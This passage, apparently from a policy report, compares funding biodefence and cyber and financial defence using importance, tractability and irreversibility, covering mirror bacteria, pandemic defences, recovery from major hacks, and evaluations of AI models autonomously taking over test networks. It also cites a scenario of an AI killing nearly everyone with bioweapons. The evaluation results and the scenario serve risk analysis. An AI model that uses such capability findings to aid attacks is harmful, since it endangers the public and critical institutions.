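Many charitable funders already compare problems by their importance (how much harm each one does), tractability and neglectedness. In the example above, cyber is twice as important as biology because its expected loss is $200 billion, compared with $100 billion for biology. It is also twice as tractable, since $100 million cuts the expected loss by 2 percent in cyber and 1 percent in biology. Multiplying the two advantages makes the cyber service four times as valuable, the same result as the allocation rule gives when w is 1.

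Neglectedness is mainly evidence of tractability. If few people have worked on a problem, the cheapest and most effective measures are probably still available. But a funder who has already measured what her next dollar would achieve shouldn't give a neglected problem extra credit, which would be another kind of double counting. Irreversibility belongs under importance, because a permanent loss does more harm than a temporary one.

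Millett and Snyder-Beattie provide a full example of this approach. They calculate the cost of saving a year of life as:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the defense, N is the number of attacks expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each attack, and R is the fraction of the risk the defense removes. N × L measures importance, and R ÷ C measures tractability. They also suggest that governments may have neglected unlikely but extreme risks, in which case cheap improvements probably remain.

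"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" assumes that strengthening health systems for a century would cost about $250 billion. It assumes this would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because someone who designed a disease to threaten humanity would probably try to defeat medical defenses. Reducing extinction risk is still far cheaper per life-year, at between about 12 cents and $1,600, compared with $250,000 to $2.5 million for attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people.

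They reach this result without an irreversibility weight, because L already counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Adding a weight of 10 would lower the lowest estimate from about 12 cents to about 1 cent, but only by counting those generations again.

The result depends heavily on how much weight future years get. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future years by 1 to 5 percent a year, reducing extinction risk cost more than ordinary health care in two of their three models. They still judged it better value than defense against biological attacks with few casualties. Because their estimates of the chance that disease will cause human extinction within a century range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100, they recommend funding more research on the risks before spending large sums to reduce them. Their study compares only biological threats, so it can't show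 that biology should come before cyber.

A funder who could estimate all these quantities would not need a separate rule about irreversibility. But if she has no idea which of two services works better and the expected losses are similar, she could reasonably use the rule and choose the one that protects against permanent harm. That makes irreversibility a tie-breaker, a much smaller role than its advocates give it.

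### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defense by stage instead of by domain. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. A threat has to get past all three layers to wipe out humanity, so its probability of doing so is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction. With the made-up values c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the probability of extinction is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

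Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the probability of extinction. But subtracting 0.05 from each would halve c, cut g by a quarter and reduce e to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare how many times they can halve each probability. A large asteroid impact, for instance, would almost certainly be a global catastrophe, and people could do little to change that, so funders would do better to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

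When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a threat, a large budget should usually cover all three, since the cheapest improvements in any one layer eventually run out. If a small budget would run out before then, the funder should spend it where it does the most good. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they don't address how to divide money between risks, so their method can't settle whether biology or cyber comes first, but it can help a funder decide what to buy within each.

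Ranking domains by their irreversible share has a weakness, because defenders can change that share. If a power company stores spare transformers in a safe place, it doesn't prevent attacks, but a blackout that might have lasted a year may last a week. The allocation rule partly accounts for this. If a defense turns $1 billion of irreversible loss into recoverable loss, its value is (w − 1) billion dollars. An accurate loss figure would also fall, because a short blackout costs less than a long one. A domain with a high irreversible share may therefore need repair capacity more than better prevention.

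Defense against recoverable disasters can also help with irreversible ones. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether pandemics or nuclear war could kill everyone. It argues that a civilization that handles such catastrophes well would have more resources, better coordination and more foresight to deal with any threat that could cause extinction. If that is right, a funder who ignores recoverable losses may leave people less able to prevent irreversible ones.

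General resilience has limits too. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand threats including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyber attacks, finds no place on Earth resilient to all of them. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization help against several threats, but many of these strengths conflict. Even Australia, which is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, would still depend on international trade and cooperation.

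## Biological attacks

Of the five domains, biology best fits the argument for ranking by irreversibility. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so an attacker who infects a few people may go on to harm millions without doing anything more. Some malicious software also copies itself, but people can stop it more easily because a software company can send one patch to millions of computers overnight. To stop a pathogen with a vaccine, people have to design it, test it, manufacture it and inject it into each person, while the disease keeps spreading and causing deaths that cannot be undone.

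In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks what individuals and small groups could destroy with the help of powerful AI. Biology worries him most by far, because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it. He ranks cyber attacks lower because they are much less likely to kill people, certainly on the scale of a biological attack, and because he sees at least some hope that cyber defense could keep up with AI-led attacks if people invest in it properly. He thinks people should probably worry substantially more about someone using AI to seize power than about this kind of destruction.

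Amodei is ranking dangers, and his two reasons have opposite effects on a budget. A funder has less reason to spend on stopping cyber attacks if they kill fewer people, but more reason if cyber defense can keep up, because each dollar then removes more risk.

RAND, an American research organization, has studied the offense-defense balance in biology more systematically. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, describes five asymmetries. According to Stephen Turner's summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of them favor the attacker:

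- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines.
- An attack costs far less than the defense against it.
- An attacker can pick one agent, time and place, while defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible engineered ones.
- An attacker can fail many times and try again, while a single defensive failure could be catastrophic.

Defenders have better access to money, equipment and open science, though the RAND team thinks this advantage may shrink.

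The score of four to one is less informative than it looks, since the asymmetries needn't be equally important. Some also apply outside biology. Turner begins by observing that a cyber attacker needs to find only one overlooked flaw, so this asymmetry can't explain why biology should come before cyber. Protecting bodies is slow and expensive, which distinguishes biology better. The long list of pathogens also matters less if one defense works against all of them, as a good mask does against anything people inhale.

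### Mirror bacteria

The clearest case of irreversible biological harm would be a release of mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would have left-handed DNA and right-handed proteins, the mirror images of the forms found in all known life. Immune systems evolved to recognize the usual forms, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. In 2024, Kate Adamala and other scientists warned against creating such organisms. According to Amodei's account of the accompanying report, someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades.

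Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 cost-effectiveness study, later ran the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared living with mirror bacteria in the environment to everyone losing their immune system. The bacteria might infect many species of animals and possibly plants, and they could persist in soil and dust. Some antibiotics might work, but he estimated that the entire American output, including drugs for farm animals, would cover only about 10 percent of the population. Those people would need the drugs every day for life, and nobody could treat the forests and crops. Antibiotic factories also need electricity and healthy workers, so an outbreak could halt production of the drugs needed to respond to it.

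Experts disagree about how bad a release of mirror bacteria would be. Amodei describes a worst case in which the bacteria crowd out all other life. Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect them to take over whole ecosystems, because they would find little to eat in soil and would adapt slowly. He pictures tiny traces of them almost everywhere. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10 percent but probably not above 80 percent. The release would be irreversible in either case, because nobody could remove the bacteria, but the size of the harm is much less certain.

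The main defense against mirror bacteria so far has been an agreement among scientists. Most of those who once wanted to build them now oppose the idea. Snyder-Beattie guesses that this consensus has cut the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four, to perhaps 0.25 percent. If he is roughly right, a few conversations among specialists reduced the risk more than a large stockpile could have, so the most irreversible danger in a domain isn't necessarily the most expensive to reduce.

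### The chance of extinction

Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1 to 3 percent chance that a biological catastrophe of any kind will threaten human survival within our lifetimes. He suggests that a pathogen could spread for years before its victims fell ill, or persist in the environment so that isolation from other people didn't help. A hostile AI, which no disease could harm, might also attack repeatedly. He doesn't show how he would calculate the estimate from these possibilities, so it is the personal judgment of someone who has worked on the problem for years. It lies around the top of the range he and Millett published in 2017, of 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100 per century.

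A funder's decision could depend on where in that range the true risk falls. Suppose, generously, that $1 billion of defense would halve the risk of extinction, and count only the 8 billion people alive today. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it saves an expected 80 million lives (1 percent of 8 billion) at $12.50 each. If the risk is 1.6 in a million, halving it saves an expected 6,400 lives at about $156,000 each. The cost per life differs by a factor of 12,500, more than any plausible irreversibility weight could offset.

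Ordinary pandemics are another reason to fund biodefense. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of roughly even odds that a pandemic at least as bad as Covid will occur within 25 years. A defense that also works against ordinary pandemics is a safer investment for a funder who distrusts estimates of extinction risk.

Snyder-Beattie chose biology because he thought it tractable and extremely neglected, with fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies for the worst cases. His choice follows the ordinary method of comparing importance, tractability and neglectedness. Irreversibility doesn't explain it, because extinction caused by AI would be just as permanent, and he accepts that AI could pose a larger risk of extinction, perhaps 30 percent.

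### How much AI helps attackers

The probability of a biological attack depends partly on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from using AI. Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to cause a plague the skills to do it. He observes that few people have both the desire and the skills, because a skilled virologist usually has a career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill at random usually lacks the training and patience.

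Developers' tests gave some support to this worry. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed its models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. By January 2026, he believed that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology training through the whole process. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, reports that OpenAI said in June 2025 that its upcoming models would reach its "high" level of biological capability. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on problems about troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

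A model can do well on such problems without helping a beginner in the laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76.

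These numbers are too small to settle the question. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval puts the success rate with AI anywhere from about a fifth of the unaided rate to almost three times that rate, so the trial is compatible with both no uplift and the doubling that Anthropic reported. It is strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not make most novices competent, since about 95 percent of those with AI help failed. But developers have released stronger models since then, and the trial doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

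RAND researchers have reached different conclusions over time, partly because the models changed. An early RAND study found that the language models of its day did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from instructions. Steph Guerra, lead author of a later report, said in RAND's announcement of it (2026) that AI is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack. But in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra said that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path, and that the risk over the whole path is very hard to test.

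Laboratory trials can't measure how many people would attempt a biological attack. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that few people may want to. An attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and could take months of patience that most violent people don't have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks a lack of motive is flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists can be very patient and a rare motive has to arise only once.

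The number of attempts matters as much as uplift, as an invented example shows. If ten people a decade attempt an attack and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 per decade. If AI doubles each person's chance and triples the number who try, the expected number rises sixfold, to 0.06. Neither change makes the resulting deaths more irreversible. Uplift raises the expected loss from biological attacks, which is a reason to spend more on biodefense whatever weight a funder gives to irreversible losses.

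### Prevention and response

Amodei expects little from defense once an attack has begun. A pathogen spreads on its own, but responders must organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people almost at once, and he thinks much of the damage would occur before they could. He supports research into better defenses and says technology may eventually shift the balance toward defense, but until then he wants to rely mainly on prevention.

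If he is right, a dollar spent on responding to biological attacks may achieve little, even though they can cause some of the worst irreversible losses. A biosecurity-first strategy would then have to fund prevention, much of which a foundation can't control. AI companies decide what safeguards to put on their models, and governments decide whether to require checks such as the screening of DNA orders. Guerra's team also found that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

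Snyder-Beattie agrees that prevention comes first. He calls it "Plan A" and said that it received most of his program's budget. He differs from Amodei mainly in what he expects from a backup plan. He thinks people who say that biology favors the attacker confuse two claims. He accepts the first, that attack costs far less than defense, which puts the balance far below 1 by the measure defined earlier. But he rejects the second, that biological attackers will get through however much defenders spend, as attackers long could with nuclear missiles.

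He rejects it because a pathogen has to reach a person physically. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. An attacker infects the first person, and the defender may be unable to save that person. But the defender can put up walls between the boxes, which no virus or bacterium can get through. The attacker's cost advantage may therefore matter less than it seems, if the walls are cheap and people can put them up in time.

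His "four pillars" plan is meant to provide such walls. The first three pillars would keep people alive and essential services running while scientists work on the fourth. He thinks the first three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

| Pillar | Purpose | Estimated cost | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | Protect the workers who keep power, water and hospitals running | $300 million for 30 million masks at $10 each | Whether the price falls to $10 and people wear the masks properly |
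| Protected buildings | Give people clean air where they can eat and sleep without masks | $5–10 million a year to develop and test emergency methods | Whether improvised methods work in ordinary buildings |
| Detection | Find an unfamiliar pathogen before most people catch it | Less than $100 million a year | Whether the system notices a silent pathogen early enough |
| Medical countermeasures | End the emergency with vaccines or treatments | Outside the $1 billion | How long they take, and whether they can work against every pathogen |

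The respirators are reusable masks made of a rubbery material that seals against the face. They block about 99 percent of particles, which cuts what the wearer inhales by a factor of 100. If the masks also filter exhaled breath, transmission between two wearers falls by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles. Each mask works for six months without new filters and lasts about 20 years in storage, so a $10 mask costs 50 cents per person per year. But the masks sold for about $50 when he gave the interview, and at that price 30 million would cost $1.5 billion, more than the budget for all three pillars.

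For buildings, he is interested in ultraviolet light and in germ-killing vapors such as propylene glycol, which theaters use in fog machines. In a sealed room, such vapors can cut the number of live pathogens in the air by a factor of about 10,000. Real rooms leak, so he expects a factor closer to 30. That is still useful, but the gap is a good reason to test these methods before anyone depends on them.

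Detection has to come early because infections grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To give a month's warning before most people are infected, a system must detect the pathogen when it has infected only about 0.1 percent of the population.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, estimated what such defenses would require in the United States. They concluded that physical defenses are plausible against a pathogen that spreads fast, one that spreads silently, and one that persists in the environment. For the fast pathogen, they would stockpile respirators for vital workers and air-cleaning equipment for their workplaces. To detect the silent one, they would read 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from wastewater at ten international airports, along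 with 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

They also assumed an almost ideal public response, with officials acting fast and people widely complying, because they wanted to find out whether the equipment could work at all. Covid gives little reason to expect such a response. Snyder-Beattie answers that Covid was deadly enough to kill many people but not frightening enough to make everyone take precautions, and that people would take more care against something worse. He points to SARS, a deadlier coronavirus that South Korea contained. But fear helps only after people know about the danger. If a pathogen spreads undetected, people may not put on their masks until most of them are infected, so the first pillar depends on the third.

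The pathogen that persists in the environment is the hardest of the three to defend against and the most like mirror bacteria. Patel and colleagues considered protecting people from it with fully enclosed suits and shelters that keep outside air from leaking in. They recommended building and testing prototypes, an earlier stage than the stockpile they proposed for the fast pathogen. Snyder-Beattie thinks his masks have a decent chance of being enough even here, but that workers might need much more protection. Physical defense is therefore least certain against the attack whose damage would be hardest to undo.

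### Stacking small reductions

Buterin is also more hopeful than Amodei, though he relies on measures that work in the background of daily life. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin argues that several modest defenses could together stop an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quarantine based on fast tests by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5.

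Together, the three measures reduce transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If that number is 15, the measures reduce it to 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.83. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases then shrinks with each round of infection and ends after about 600 cases in total.

Weaker measures, with factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.25, would reduce the reproduction number by a factor of 3.75, leaving it at 4. The same 100 cases would then lead to 400 in the next round and more than 100,000 in the fifth. These measures could still stop a less contagious disease, since they would reduce a reproduction number of 3 to 0.8.

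Patchy adoption alone could produce factors that low. Suppose that cleaner air cuts transmission to a quarter, but only in half of the places where people infect one another. Average transmission then falls to 62.5 percent of what it was, a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. If the other two measures also reach only half of the people they should, their factors fall from 3 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 1.2. Together, the three measures would reduce a reproduction number of 15 to about 5. In this simple model, all three would have to reach about 97 percent of people and places to bring it below 1.

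The multiplication also assumes that the measures don't overlap. If quick tests keep infected people at home, clean air in their offices prevents fewer infections. Buterin offers his factors as rough guesses and thinks future technology could do much better. He admits that many of his measures may be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world. But the scenario he was answering assumes enormous technical progress by 2030, and he argues that defenders would share in it. He also says his argument doesn't cover mirror life and fails if an attacker can hack the defenses.

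Even so, a defense that fails to stop an outbreak may discourage someone from starting one. Buterin argues that a powerful AI might not attack if the attack would probably fail in part. The August 2026 RAND strategy applies similar reasoning to human attackers. Three of its nine recommended measures are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and rapid response. Elizabeth Sherwood Randall, who led a report on biology and security for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls her version of the idea "deterrence by resilience."

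Deterrence works only on attackers who weigh their chances. RAND's researchers expect it to matter most against well-funded groups and states, while cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual with little expertise. The disturbed loner Amodei worries about may not care how many people have masks, but a government deciding whether to start a weapons program might. A stockpile of respirators could therefore help prevent a state attack as well as protect people during one.

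## Cyber and financial attacks

Cyber attacks mostly alter or copy information, and financial attacks mostly move money. Victims can usually replace what they lose, because people can back up information and one dollar is as good as another. But replacing it takes time, working tools and someone willing to pay, and a few kinds of loss can't be replaced.

### How victims repair computers

Suppose ransomware locks a hospital's files. The staff first disconnect the infected machines so that the malware can't spread. They find out how the intruder got in and close the hole, often by installing a patch. Then they wipe the machines, reinstall the software from clean copies, restore the hospital's data from a backup made before the break-in, and change every password and digital key the intruder could have seen. If they reconnect the restored machines before closing the hole, or keep the old passwords,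 the intruder can come straight back.

After a cyberattack on a hospital, software is the easiest thing to replace because its makers keep exact copies. The hospital's own records are harder to replace. If the last backup dates from Sunday night and the attack comes on Friday evening, staff have to re-enter five days of records from paper and memory.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore tells organizations to keep tested backups and be able to isolate and recover damaged systems while critical services keep running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

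Recoverable losses can still be enormous. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused more than $250 billion of losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, according to an estimate cited in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. The writer led a bank's response to several worms. His bank had a strong security team, but that made no difference because the worms exploited flaws in Microsoft's software.

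### How banks and markets undo losses

When a thief moves money between ordinary bank accounts, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze it and send it back. This works only while the money is still there, so the thief tries to withdraw it or pass it on quickly. If the recall fails, a bank or insurer may refund the victim. The thief keeps the money, but the loss moves from a person who might never recover to an institution that can spread it over many customers. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into making a domestic payment.

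Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes, and the exchanges later canceled trades at prices more than 60 percent above or below the level just before the crash. They could also cancel trades after an attacker flooded the market with false orders.

An attack on a payment system could leave a sound bank short of cash because it can't collect what others owe it. The central bank can lend it cash against assets such as government bonds until the system works again. The loan also protects other banks that would run short if the first one missed its payments. But the central bank needs reliable records to know what the borrower owns.

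### Four large attacks

These remedies worked to very different degrees in four well-known attacks.

| Attack | Taken or destroyed | What victims recovered or replaced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya malware (2017) | Over $10 billion of damage worldwide | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers | 10 days |
| Bangladesh Bank theft (2016) | $101 million, out of about $951 million attempted | About $35 million | Soon for $20 million; months for $15 million |
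| The DAO theft (2016) | Cryptocurrency worth about $50 million | Almost all of it | 33 days |
| Bybit theft (2025) | Cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion | Less than 4 percent frozen; the company replaced its customers' coins itself | Two months; 3 days |

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. In *Tipping the Scales*, a Center for a New American Security study, Caleb Withers (2025) describes how it first hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread around the world. Maersk, one of the victims, recovered quickly, but would have taken much longer without some luck. The malware wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network, but one copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

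Insurance payments were slower. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for its NotPetya losses, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck and the insurers settled in 2024, more than six years after the attack. A company with less cash might have gone bankrupt while waiting.

In the Bangladesh Bank theft, intruders used the central bank's own connection to the international payment network to send 35 transfer orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its reserves. The New York bank held back 30 of them and paid five. One payment, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka, where banks became suspicious of a misspelled name and returned the money. The other four sent $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. The thieves had sent the orders just before a weekend in Bangladesh, and the following Monday was a holiday in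 the Philippines, so the requests to stop payment came too late. Most of the money disappeared into casinos, and Bangladesh recovered only about $15 million that year.

Bangladesh's net loss was therefore about $66 million, which was 7 percent of what the thieves had tried to take and roughly 0.25 percent of the country's foreign reserves. The payments were irreversible in practice, but a central bank could absorb the loss.

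The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, the network Buterin co-founded. An attacker found a flaw in the program and moved about a third of the fund's money into an account he controlled, but the program's rules stopped him from withdrawing it for about four weeks. In that time, most of the people who ran the network agreed to adopt a new version of the shared ledger that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

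After the Bybit theft, some people called for another rewrite, but Ethereum's developers rejected it. The thieves, whom American investigators linked to North Korea, faced no waiting period and began moving the coins through many accounts at once. A rewrite was still possible in theory, but by 2025 thousands of other services depended on the ledger, and turning it back would have canceled too many payments unrelated to the theft.

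Bybit's customers lost nothing because the company used loans and purchases to replace the missing coins. An irreversible transfer therefore does not always cause an irreversible loss. If the thieves had stolen the same coins from people's savings in private digital wallets, no company would have reimbursed the owners.

### Losses that stay lost

The financial system makes payments final so that banks can trust them. If a bank could lose money weeks after receiving it because of fraud earlier in the chain, it would hesitate to pass any money on. But finality also protects a thief if no one notices the theft before the payment becomes final. India's national cyber response agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorized payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and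 Fintech Firms* (2026). These payments look legitimate because they come through the normal procedure, so the victim may not discover them until it is too late to recall them.

A refund cannot undo the theft of personal information. In November 2026, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* described break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in which criminals copied personal information about some 67,000 people. The institutions can issue new account numbers but not new dates of birth.

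Encryption protects some copied data, though perhaps only for a while. The Bank of England has warned that quantum computers may eventually break widely used encryption methods. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that current guidance gives banks until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to methods that would resist such computers, and until the end of 2035 to move the rest. The new methods won't protect data that thieves have already copied, because they can store it and wait for a computer that can decrypt it.

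Repair is also harder when many institutions fail together. If a cloud provider used by twenty banks fails, they all need the same few engineers. After recent outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank of England told financial institutions not to depend on a single provider of critical software. It also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption, and is preparing an exercise in which authorities respond to several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

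Shared backup services create a similar weakness. In one campaign the FBI described, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup product made by ConnectWise. The bureau said this gave access to more than 2,250 further organizations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* treats the figure as attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. An attacker who could both lock the files and delete the backups of 2,250 organizations would make many repairable losses permanent.

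Finally, customers may lose confidence in an institution faster than it can prove it is sound. On March 9, 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. A cyber attack could start a similar run, though none caused this one. Regulators closed the bank the following morning. Depositors got their money back because the government guaranteed every deposit that weekend, but the bank never reopened as an independent company.

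The guarantee worked because everyone agreed on what each customer owned. An intruder could undermine that agreement by quietly changing account balances for months. The backups would also contain the false balances, and the bank might have to reconstruct the correct ones from its customers' and other banks' records. Such an attack comes closest to an irreversible loss for a whole financial system, though other countries' banks would survive it and could help.

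### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had withheld from general release. One test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

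A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete.

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The figures for the newest models are very uncertain, though, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all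 of them.

In December 2026 AISI reported on a much harder simulation, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the designers had strengthened its security and left no deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

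This result is weaker than the perfect scores suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's own caveats:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber attacks.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off, and the machines lacked the latest patches.
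- A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield.

Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He also expects open-weight models with similar abilities to appear during 2027.

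AISI measured only whether the models could break in, not how much lasting damage they could do afterward or how long a victim would take to recover. The tests are therefore good evidence that a successful attack has become more likely, but much weaker evidence that a larger share of the resulting loss would be irreversible. That share may also rise somewhat, because an intruder with full control of a network can often reach its backups.

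Criminals are already using AI in attacks. ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's warning, is a free program whose AI agents carry out a break-in after a person sets the goal. Some intruders who used it gained high-level access in under three hours. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. Such tools make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit, according to *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. If that is right, the usual fixes still work against each attack.

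The damage reported so far fits this view. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. According to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, British financial firms reported more cyber incidents to their regulator in October 2026 than in any other month but one in the past five years. These disruptions are serious, but most are of a kind that organizations have repaired before.

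### When attacks outrun repair

Attacks can outpace repairs, as in the earlier transformer example, though in cyber the shortage is more likely to be of skilled people than of parts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a country has 50 emergency teams, and each takes two weeks to rebuild a victim's network. Together they can rebuild 25 networks a week, so if attackers hit 20 organizations a week, every victim gets help almost at once.

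Now suppose AI lets the attackers hit 40 a week. The teams still finish 25, so the queue grows by 15 a week. After half a year, 390 victims are waiting, and a new victim waits almost 16 weeks for a team. A business that can survive only eight weeks without its computers will go bankrupt, although its network is no harder to repair than before. In this example, such businesses start to fail after a little over four months.

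The country could keep up by training 30 more teams or by cutting the average repair time from 14 days to less than 9. Faster repair would prevent irreversible losses here even if no attacks were stopped.

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited attackers as well. Withers observes that sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which helps explain why cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI agents could remove that limit. They could also speed up repairs, but a technician may still have to visit a damaged machine, and a hospital has to check that its restored records are correct before doctors rely on them.

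### The long run and the transition

People disagree about whether attacks will keep outpacing repairs. In his reply to the AI 2027 scenario, Buterin argued that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defenders. He expects software developers to use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it, which would leave attackers none to find. Some flaws would remain where programmers misjudge what people want, or in products where security matters little, but he doesn't expect them in the systems that keep people alive. He admits that most experts are less optimistic, and that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs.

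Dan Lahav, in *The End-State Fallacy*, puts much more weight on the short term. Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, agrees that AI may one day check every line of code and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. But he objects to treating the next few years as if they will resemble that future, because AI is now increasing attackers' abilities faster than defenders'. He calls for "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration", a program much like d/acc but limited to cyber.

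A simple theory explains how the two views could both be true. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses models of invasions and cyber attacks to argue that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. War on the Rocks explains that in software, better bug finding first helps attackers discover flaws that defenders have missed, but defenders eventually find every flaw themselves.

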